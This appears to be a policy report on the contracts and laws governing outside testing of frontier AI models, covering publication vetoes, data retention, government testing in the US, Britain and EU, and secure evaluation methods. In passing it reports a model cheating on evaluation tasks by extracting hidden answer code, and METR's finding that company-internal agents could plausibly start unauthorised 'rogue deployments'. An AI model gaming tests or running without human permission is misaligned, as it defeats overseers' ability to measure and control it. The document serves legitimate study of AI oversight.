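Suppose that on 1 March an evaluator runs 100 hacking tasks on an unreleased OpenAI model. The model solves 40, and a helpful-only version of it solves 55. OpenAI releases the ordinary model on 1 April but does not release the helpful-only version. The evaluator wants to publish its results on 15 March, before the release, or on 15 April if that isn't possible.

| Contract wording | 15 March | 15 April |
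|---|---|---|
| First excerpt | Neither score without written approval | Both scores still need written approval, although the 40% score is no longer confidential under this clause |
| Second excerpt | Both scores are confidential | Both scores are still confidential |
| Third excerpt | Only what OpenAI has approved in writing | The 40% score needs no approval in noncommercial research; the 55% score does |

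These answers assume that OpenAI released exactly the model the evaluator had tested. Under the first excerpt, "versions and snapshots" count as separate models, and confidentiality depends on whether each one is public on the proposed publication date. If OpenAI adjusted the model during March, the tested snapshot never became public, and on a strict reading the 40% score remains confidential after the launch. Such a change could easily happen, as it did with o3, and the evaluator might not know about it unless the contract required OpenAI to report it.

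The third excerpt is unclear about timing. The evaluator obtained its score in March from a version that OpenAI made generally available in April. The score seems free to publish after that release, but OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers only results from a model that was already public when the evaluator tested it. The two-year limit is similarly unclear, because it runs from the date of disclosure and nobody disclosed the score to the evaluator, which produced it.

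The evaluator could avoid the argument by repeating the test on the public model in April, but this takes time and money, and the public model may not answer every prompt. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. A repeated hacking test could likewise measure the safety filters, while the evaluator's March result, obtained with fewer restrictions, remained unpublished.

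A contract should also state explicitly whether the evaluator may quote the model's raw chain of thought, since an evaluator investigating deception may have no better evidence. OpenAI gives some evaluators direct access to it, but customers may not see it even after the release. Under the third excerpt, the evaluator could apparently quote it because it is output from a generally available version. But OpenAI would have reason to call it a trade secret, since a competitor could train its own model on such reasoning.

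### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note on the terms. OpenAI had given METR API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without safety guardrails. METR could also read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its Codex software for outside assessors and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

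METR worked under what it calls a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. Both sides informally understood that the reviewers would look for confidential information and intellectual property, and would leave the conclusions about risk alone. METR states that it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

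That right covered more of the report than it may appear to. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of tasks it completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

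| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's own measurement was too uncertain to support the conclusion alone, so METR relied more on what OpenAI had told it. To the extent that those scores were not public, OpenAI could have blocked the conclusion.

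In a comment on an earlier METR evaluation, apparently the one on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed what OpenAI's reviewers had removed: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of the removals affected the conclusions or tone. Of the removed items, only the reasoning extracts might have helped readers check METR's interpretation.

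METR is describing its own work and has an interest in being invited back. But it also volunteered that OpenAI could have blocked parts of the report, which an evaluator anxious to please would have left out. The greater weakness is that METR's conclusion was reassuring, so the informal understanding was never tested by a finding that OpenAI should not release the model. As in the FrontierMath dispute, an understanding outside the contract also depends on the people who made it, and a new lawyer at OpenAI might see no reason to honour it.

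### A veto that Anthropic did not use

METR's work with Anthropic that spring is a somewhat harder test, because METR published substantial criticism while Anthropic held a veto. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

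Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%", which could mean anything from no chance to nearly an even one. Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the published sentence was inaccurate.

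The review followed this timetable:

- On 6 March, Anthropic gave METR a non-public supplement to its report.
- On 25 March, METR sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements.
- On 14 April, METR sent a draft of the review.
- On 27 April, METR sent two final versions, one on the report as it stood and one that took into account the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.
- On 8 May, METR (2026) published both.

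The mutual non-disclosure agreement between Anthropic and METR let Anthropic remove sensitive information and let METR tell readers if it had. Anthropic removed nothing. METR calls the right to remove sensitive information "editorial control", although it is closer to a confidentiality review. Anthropic also had a stronger, general power to veto publication. METR explains that the process was still a pilot and that it wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

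Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was conducting the review. This made the veto harder to use, because people would have noticed if no review appeared. Evaluators do not always have this freedom. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists relationships with developers among the information METR keeps confidential. METR normally tells only the researchers on an evaluation which developer's unreleased model they are testing.

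A veto can distort the public record even if the developer seldom uses it. Let q be the share of evaluations that reach an alarming conclusion, and v the share of those that developers block. If blocked evaluations remain secret, the share of published reports that are alarming is

q(1 − v) / (1 − qv).

If q is 20% and v is 50%, this comes to 0.10 / 0.90, or about 11%. Readers would think alarming results were about half as common as they are, even though every published report was honest. If evaluators could announce each evaluation when it began, readers would at least see that one report in ten was missing.

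### The Frontier Risk Report

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May 2026, METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. It tested their internal models, with access to the chain of thought, and reviewed non-public evidence on whether the companies could control their own AI agents.

METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but METR says the companies "had no editorial control". METR's lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026), who advised on the agreements, say the private reports were part of the pilot.

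METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises METR's finding that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it from a serious effort to shut it down. METR expects more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It also writes that the depth of its access let it drop caveats that earlier projects had needed.

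These terms are better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol because each developer could withhold its evidence but could not control the conclusions. Withholding evidence can still affect what METR publishes, though. If a company refuses to release the only fact supporting a conclusion, METR has to publish the conclusion without that support, weaken it, or leave it out. METR's summaries of the terms don't make clear whether it could publish a conclusion based on withheld evidence, or tell readers that a company had withheld something important.

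Working with several companies probably made disclosure easier because METR could state its main finding about "AI companies" collectively, which reveals less about any one of them. The finding is therefore less useful to someone who wants to know which companies have weaker safeguards. Some incidents that the companies had reported to METR privately appeared in its public material, so the approval process let through at least some embarrassing evidence.

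### Anthropic's four grounds for review

Anthropic used a more exact review clause in a programme it piloted in 2026 for studying how people use Claude. METR and two university groups, at Stanford and Oxford, each had a sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic limited its contractual right of review to user privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy (Anthropic, 2026). The three groups are allowed to publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic.

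"Research accuracy" is the easiest of these grounds to stretch, because a company can describe almost any unwelcome interpretation as inaccurate. Anthropic reports in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that it requested some corrections, all to descriptions of how its analysis software works. That is a sensible use of the ground, and a contract could limit companies to it by allowing corrections to descriptions of the method but not to the conclusions.

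Like Meta in its election studies, Anthropic exercised its main control before anyone wrote a report. It chose partners it already knew and trusted, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed each study's final design. The researchers wrote questions but never saw a conversation. Claude answered the questions for each conversation in the sample, and the software grouped the answers into categories. Anthropic's staff checked every category before handing over the results.

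| Research group | Categories removed or redacted | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic shared most of the categories that described misuse of Claude, but removed those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. It gave a brief reason for each removal, published the percentages, and released the exact outputs that the researchers had received. Readers usually learn far less about what a developer has withheld.

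The Oxford figures leave out one removal. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the group's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading categories. The explanation is plausible, since the researchers had tested their questions on a public set of conversations, and some that worked well there went wrong on real Claude traffic. But outsiders cannot check it because they are not allowed to read the conversations.

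Only the Stanford group had finished its write-up when Anthropic described the pilot, so there is little evidence yet of how the company treats completed research it dislikes. The clause would also need to be stricter for tests of unreleased models. Nearly everything about such a model is confidential, so the third ground alone could justify removing most of the findings.

### Payment and credits

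OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in money, API credits (prepaid use of its models), or both, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please OpenAI, but an assessor that needs the income still has to consider whether OpenAI will hire it again.

Payment may also affect who owns the findings. A company that buys services normally expects to own what it buys, and the OpenAI excerpts that treat the evaluator as a supplier give the company more control than the one that refers to a researcher, which exempts results from public models. Confirming that payment explains the difference would require the full agreements, but an evaluator offered money should check whether it is also being asked to sign the supplier's terms. A developer can pay for testing without imposing such terms, as xAI did when it paid Epoch AI to test Grok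 4.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations. It is funded mainly by donations and refuses them from employees of leading AI companies, according to its website. But it accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew the tokens after a bad report, METR would have to pay for that work another way, so they create some of the dependence that METR avoids by refusing payment. A contract could reduce this pressure by fixing the number of tokens before the test and letting the evaluator use them regardless of its findings.

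Cooperation with developers would matter even if tokens were free. METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and 12 of them came from partnerships with a developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which release their weights, so METR could test them without asking the developers.

### Tasks, transcripts and data retention

OpenAI's contract excerpts protect the company's secrets in detail but do little to protect the evaluator's test questions. The exception for information the evaluator already had lets the evaluator go on using its old questions, but does not stop OpenAI from keeping or using them.

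Evaluators have less control over new questions. Suppose an evaluator sees an unreleased model make a strange mistake and writes ten questions to investigate it. Under the first excerpt, work that the evaluator created "through use of" a non-public model is OpenAI's confidential information. Read literally, this would bar the evaluator from using those questions to test Google's next model without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI probably didn't intend this, and the contract could prevent it with a sentence reserving the evaluator's rights to its tasks and methods.

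METR protects developers' material more strictly than its own. Only the researchers on an evaluation may generate or see an unreleased model's outputs, and they refer to the model by a codename, such as "playful-panda". METR shares its tasks more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of its methodology. Because a transcript contains both a task and an output, it presumably falls under the stricter rule. The person who wrote a task may therefore be unable to see how the model answered it, despite being well placed to notice a fault in the task.

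Developers usually protect evaluation data through zero data retention. OpenAI provides it "where needed" but does not explain who decides when that is. ARC Prize requires it from every developer whose models it tests.

These agreements were less secure than evaluators may have assumed. When Anthropic introduced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' platforms. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the new rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators responded by withholding their proprietary questions from Fable 5.

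A developer may have good reasons to keep records of how people use a powerful model, especially to investigate misuse. But a promise that the developer can cancel by changing its general policy is of limited use to an evaluator whose questions took years to write. The testing contract should override later policies. If the developer can't accept that, it should have to give notice before a policy change takes effect, so that the evaluator can stop sending questions.

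### The case for review, and METR's warning

OpenAI justifies reviewing evaluators' reports by saying that non-disclosure agreements let it share information it would otherwise withhold. METR largely agrees. It sees value in developers showing outsiders technical details in confidence, and considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check a report for secrets the evaluator has accidentally revealed. A developer can also correct factual mistakes in the report.

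The same fact may be both a trade secret and essential evidence about risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* relied partly on information about how the companies had built their models. METR learned that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out, which was one reason to think that people could monitor a model by reading its reasoning. METR could publish this general fact without the designs behind it, but other facts may be harder to separate from trade secrets.

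Letting developers remove agreed secrets and comment on errors would meet most of OpenAI's stated concerns without giving developers the power to approve the whole report. The exchange of drafts between METR and Anthropic did not need a veto to work. Developers can reply that they cannot list every secret in advance, and that several harmless details may together reveal something valuable. They may also share less if they lose their veto. But NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's findings for on-site work, while still requiring evaluators with the least access to get approval before they publish. At least one developer therefore seems willing to share more without a veto.

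METR has warned readers since its early work not to treat these evaluations as audits. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect whether a model was released. By June 2026 it had much better access and could publish a detailed report, but it still wrote that the public should not rely on the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

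The warning matters most when a developer cites an outside test as evidence that its model is safe. METR's opinion that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical threshold is informed and appears sincere, but a regulator or customer that treated it as clearance would be relying on a report that OpenAI had the right to approve.

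## Government testers: voluntary agreements in the United States and Britain, legal powers in the European Union

Governments also test models before release. They have knowledge that private evaluators like METR usually lack, such as classified intelligence on how a hostile state might use a model. Unlike private evaluators, they must also respond to public requests for their records. In the United States and Britain, government testers need the developer's consent, while the European Commission can demand access under the EU's AI Act and fine a company that refuses.

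### The American agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

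The Trump administration later reorganised the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the parties had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Neither the old nor the new texts are public, so outsiders can't tell what OpenAI and Anthropic gained or gave up.

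| Matter | What NIST has announced | What only the unpublished texts could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Access before and after release | How many days the testers get |
| Version | Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or no safeguards | Whether they have to, and whether they must explain how the version differs from the product |
| Place | The agreements support testing in classified environments | Whether the weights ever leave the developer's machines |
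| People | Evaluators from across government may take part | Which agencies may keep transcripts |
| Results | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of models that were still unreleased | Who may publish, and whether the developer reviews the text first |

Classified testing makes it more pressing to settle who controls the weights. Officials may not send classified questions to a computer the government has not approved for classified material, so they cannot test through an ordinary API. Either a copy of the model has to run on a classified government system, or the developer has to run it on an approved system with cleared staff. Under the first arrangement, the government would hold the weights, at least during the test.

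The two announcements also describe the tester differently. The 2024 text is mainly about safety research, while the 2026 text focuses on national security and calls CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in government. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that a body that has this role and works through voluntary agreements is not independent of the industry, however rigorous its security tests.

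### A complete NIST contract

Another NIST programme, ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), invites companies to submit chatbots for research. NIST has published the full template of the contract they sign, the *Data Transfer Agreement*. The chatbots do harmless jobs such as planning meals, and NIST states that it will not use the tests for oversight or certification. The template is therefore weak evidence of what CAISI's agreements contain, but it shows what a federal agency is willing to put in writing.

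The developer keeps the chatbot on its own servers and gives NIST connecting software and access credentials. A contractor builds a web page where members of the public and expert testers talk to the chatbot. NIST records the conversations, and trained assessors score them.

| Material | Who may hold it | Who may publish it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting software and credentials | Both sides | The developer | NIST deletes them within 60 days, except for one secure copy to show that it followed the rules |
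| The chatbot's answers | Both sides | NIST at any time; the developer once the project ends | No duty to delete |
| Users' questions | NIST; the developer if it records them | NIST | No duty to delete |
| Scores and assessors' judgments | NIST | NIST | No duty to delete |

The contract defines the chatbot's answers as "Non-Proprietary Data", which settles whether a model's outputs belong to the model's owner. The biological agreements leave that question open when applied to AI. NIST may publish the answers, the scores and its own analysis once the contractor has removed personal details about users and assessors. The developer has no right to see a draft and cannot impose a waiting period.

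A developer also cannot suppress a bad result by withdrawing. Either side may end the agreement on 30 days' notice. NIST then has to stop using the chatbot, but it keeps the answers already generated and may still publish them. NIST keeps the rights to any inventions its employees make during the project.

A technical appendix covers changes to the product during the test, the problem that later cast doubt on Meta's election studies. Every session must start from the same state, which may not change during the research. The chatbot may not carry anything over between sessions, and nobody at the company may write its answers.

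The contract protects the test questions poorly. It bars a developer that records the conversations from publishing the users' side of them, but not from training a later model on them. The rule against learning between sessions covers only the chatbot under test. This omission matters little when the questions are about dinner, but in a contract for unseen cyberattack tasks it would let the developer train on the test.

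Two other clauses reflect NIST's position as a public body. One bars the developer from claiming or implying that the government endorses its product. The other preserves federal employees' right to report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to an inspector general, or to inform Congress. OpenAI's three published contract excerpts contain no comparable exception, though the full contracts may.

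A developer could not sensibly accept all these terms for an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, because some of the model's answers might be working attack instructions. CAISI's agreements presumably treat outputs as confidential, which raises the question of how firmly an agency can promise that.

### What an agency can promise

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request records that a federal agency holds, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. A contract cannot add an exemption, so an official who signs a confidentiality clause is in effect promising to use the existing ones.

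Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information qualifies at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Model weights easily meet the first condition, and a sentence in the testing agreement can meet the second. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses such secrets without legal authority can be imprisoned for up to a year. The Act also prevents CAISI from publishing a developer's design just because it thinks the public ought to know.

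The developer can also avoid the problem by handing over less. FOIA applies only to records that an agency possesses and controls, which normally excludes weights that stay on the developer's servers. It still covers transcripts that the agency stores, and officials then have to separate what they may withhold from what they must release.

The government's own test questions have weaker protection, so an unclassified test set could be harder to keep secret than the design of the model it tests. Exemption 4 applies to information obtained from outside the government, so it doesn't cover questions that CAISI's staff wrote. Agencies used to withhold some such material under Exemption 2, but the Supreme Court narrowed that exemption to personnel matters in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). Officials can classify a test set if its release would damage national security, which brings it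 under Exemption 1. A separate statute on cooperative research lets federal laboratories protect some results for up to five years, but NIST has not announced whether CAISI's agreements fall under it.

Agencies can't promise complete deletion either, because federal law forbids them to destroy records except under approved schedules. This helps explain why NIST reserves a copy in the ARIA contract.

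### The unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), and the White House began to build a second system of testing around the intelligence agencies. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".

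Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for access to those models. A developer would give the government access for up to 30 days before it planned to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public launch. The order calls for "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the details to the framework. It rules out any mandatory licence. It creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose weights leaked would have to rely on other laws or a separate contract. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) advised companies to weigh the intellectual-property and competitive implications before taking part.

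CAISI's public reports stopped soon afterwards. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says officials had told CAISI to pause them while the administration carried out the order. In a letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) questioned the two White House officials responsible. By November CAISI had still not resumed publication, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Most disputes over publication in private testing concern the developer's veto, but here the tester's own superiors stopped it from publishing, which no clause in a developer's contract could have prevented.

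The administration finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented the final version to a larger group of companies, and those present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House then decided to show the text only to participating companies.

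People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers only closed models. During the review, officials from several agencies would examine a model kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. This could mean that the government stores a copy of the weights or that the developer runs the model in its own secure facility. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they would release.

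In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even the companies at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the document setting out the terms and were essentially relying on memory. Sources said it was still unclear who would review the models and how to define a covered model. A developer would be unwise to hand over weights on these terms alone, so any company that takes part presumably signs something more specific. Firms that officials never briefed have even less information, and Semafor found concern in the industry that they might not volunteer.

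Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Berg (2026), in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, quotes the group's description of a "secret de facto regulatory regime". On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. The accompanying index lists the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

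The government cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 for the framework, which cover classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal documents. It did not cite Exemption 4, which would cover the developers' trade secrets. Its use of Exemptions 1 and 5 looks open to challenge. In August an official had defended the secrecy by telling Axios that the White House need not broadcast unclassified material to everyone, which suggests that at least part of the text was unclassified. Exemption 5 is also hard to apply to a finished document that officials had shown to outside companies.

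Even if Protect Democracy wins, the most useful terms might stay secret. The group originally also asked for the contractual arrangements, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*. It later narrowed its request to the framework, the list of trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms of a related clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The narrower request does not include agreements with individual developers.

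White House documents issued since August add little on how testers should handle models. Six companies signed an accord on 29 September that commits them to audits and third-party evaluations, but it is only one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House, a move that a White House official blamed on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more money.

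### Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has no legal power to demand a model either. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed in principle to government testing, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet given the institute access to their models before release. Cooperation improved later in 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published a report on each.

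The British government has since published memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). These are short statements of intent that cover much besides testing, such as the use of AI in public services. Anthropic's provides for continued work with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks, and OpenAI's provides for a programme to share technical information. Google DeepMind also has a research memorandum with UK AISI, in which it promises to share proprietary models, data and ideas. The memoranda don't settle who keeps a transcript or how long a developer may spend reviewing a report. Separate agreements presumably do, but they are not public.

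UK AISI does not appear to have held the weights of a closed commercial model. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given the institute prototype safeguards and let it read the reasoning of the model that monitors users' conversations. This access is unusually deep but doesn't require a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had piloted white-box methods on a closed model. If they counted government testers as external, this also suggests that UK AISI had not held the weights of one.

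The institute's stated policy is to publish selected results and leave out proprietary or security-sensitive details. It does not certify any model as safe. In May 2024 it reported on five leading models identified only by colour names, so readers learned how easily the models could be jailbroken but not which company's model did worst. This anonymity makes developers more willing to cooperate, but it also makes the report much less useful to anyone choosing between their products.

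UK AISI treats its own test material in a similar way. It has released its testing software, Inspect, and many of the tests that run on it, but it withholds others that would be dangerous or lose their value if published. AgentHarm, which it helped create, tests whether AI agents carry out harmful requests and has both a public and a private part. British freedom-of-information law has exemptions for national security and for unfinished research that an authority intends to publish. Either exemption could cover unpublished questions, though officials have to weigh the public interest in releasing them.

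### The European Union

The AI Act replaces the developer's consent with a legal duty. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents the developer has supplied are not enough to show whether it is complying with the Act. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. Systemic risks are those large enough to affect the EU as a whole.

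The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights. "Further appropriate technical means" might include them, but a developer could argue that anything an API can't provide is excessive, and no court has ruled on the point yet. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fine for refusal. Before requesting access, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. It may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

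Article 78 contains the confidentiality terms that a private evaluator would have to negotiate. Officials and anyone else involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must secure it properly, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Trade secret protection has exceptions taken from an EU directive, one of which allows disclosure in the public interest to reveal wrongdoing.

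Together, the two articles give a developer most of the protection it would want from a contract, but they protect the tester's material less. Neither expressly forbids a developer from logging the Commission's questions or training on them, and neither sets a timetable for publishing an evaluation. The Commission would have to settle these points in its detailed rules or case by case.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply with the Act, deals with some of them. Under its safety chapter, signatories should use qualified independent evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and found nobody suitable. To qualify, evaluators need relevant expertise and adequate security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they receive.

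After release, the Code is more generous to evaluators than any of OpenAI's published excerpts:

- Evaluators get free access to the most capable version of the model, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards.
- The developer may use their results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and needs their express permission to train on their questions or the model's answers.
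- The developer may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who publish findings, provided they have followed basic rules such as not misusing users' data.
- The developer's disclosure policy may delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in exceptional cases.

Six weeks is a reasonable time to fix a serious fault in a product already on sale. The developer still chooses its evaluators and may set different requirements for each kind of access, so these terms help only the evaluators it admits. They also bind only companies that signed the Code. Meta declined to sign, although the Act still applies to it.

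The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By early December, it had apparently not published an Article 92 evaluation. That is unsurprising after four months, since the AI Office will usually ask for documents before it asks for a model. Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to announce a request for access, so an evaluation could be under way without the public knowing.

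### Refusal and compulsion

Developers can refuse testing by CAISI and UK AISI, so both have to offer them something. They offer expertise, early warning of faults and a good relationship with government, and so far they have kept most of what they learn confidential. In return, they get early access to models. CAISI has tested some models that companies never released, whereas the AI Act's duties mainly concern models on the European market.

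American developers are under informal pressure to agree to voluntary testing. A source told Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and legal commentary on Mondaq said that taking part may prove close to mandatory in practice. The government can also restrict a model by other means. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the government forced Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer that remembers this may agree to a test without much bargaining, but because the pressure is informal, it doesn't know what the consequences of refusing would be.

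In the EU, a developer that fails to give access under Article 92 can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If the company thinks there is a 60% chance of paying that in full, refusing has an expected cost of €360 million. If the Commission asks for the weights, the company must also estimate the risk of a leak, which it thinks would cost it €50 billion. If it believes the chance of a leak is 1%, handing over the weights has an expected cost of €500 million, and it does better to refuse and go to court. If stronger security reduces that chance to 0.2%, the expected cost falls to €100 million, and it does better to comply.

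The example leaves out the cost of bad findings and the Commission's separate power to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It also concerns a request for weights, the hardest request the Commission could make. API access carries far less risk to the weights, so a fine of this size should usually be enough to secure it. When the Commission asks for the weights themselves, however, developers would keep some of the leverage that Bucknall and colleagues feared a legal duty would remove, because refusing is worth the fine when the tester's security is poor.

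Legal powers are less effective at getting developers to help. The Commission can require a developer to open an API and supply documents, but an engineer who volunteers that a test is using the wrong settings may save the evaluator weeks. As in Meta's election studies, truthful answers are of limited use to outsiders who don't know what to ask. The Commission's structured dialogue may therefore produce more useful information than a formal demand, and the possibility of such a demand gives developers more reason to take part.

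## Testing without handing over the weights or the questions

A secure enclave could keep both the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions secret during a test. Google first used the method with real secrets in 2026, on a small model. Cheaper measures, such as a supervised room, reduce the developer's risk but usually leave the evaluator's questions exposed.

### Why evaluators need secrecy

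Bucknall and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that protecting the evaluator's secrets matters as much as protecting the developer's, because otherwise outsiders cannot fully trust a test's independence or results.

They also want evaluators to be able to hide their scoring methods. Besides the Volkswagen case, they give the example of a classifier that the evaluator judges by its true positive rate, the share of real cases it catches. Suppose a safety filter receives 100 harmful requests and 900 harmless ones, and blocks 80 of the harmful and 9 of the harmless. Its true positive rate is 80%. A developer that knew the evaluator would measure nothing else could make the filter stricter, so that it blocked 99 harmful requests and 450 harmless ones. The score would rise to 99%, but the filter would block half of all harmless requests.

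Bucknall and colleagues found that most earlier proposals for secure testing protected only the developer.

| Proposal | Protection for the developer | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| An API that runs the evaluator's own code (2023) | The evaluator never receives the model | The developer has to read and approve all the code |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs (2024) | The weights stay secret | The developer sees the whole audit |
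| Deeper access on the developer's servers (2024) | The weights never leave | So do the evaluator's questions, which pass through the same servers |
| OpenMined's enclave pilot (2024) | The weights stay secret | The evaluator could see the model's architecture, and the pilot covered only benchmark tests |

They also suggest a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

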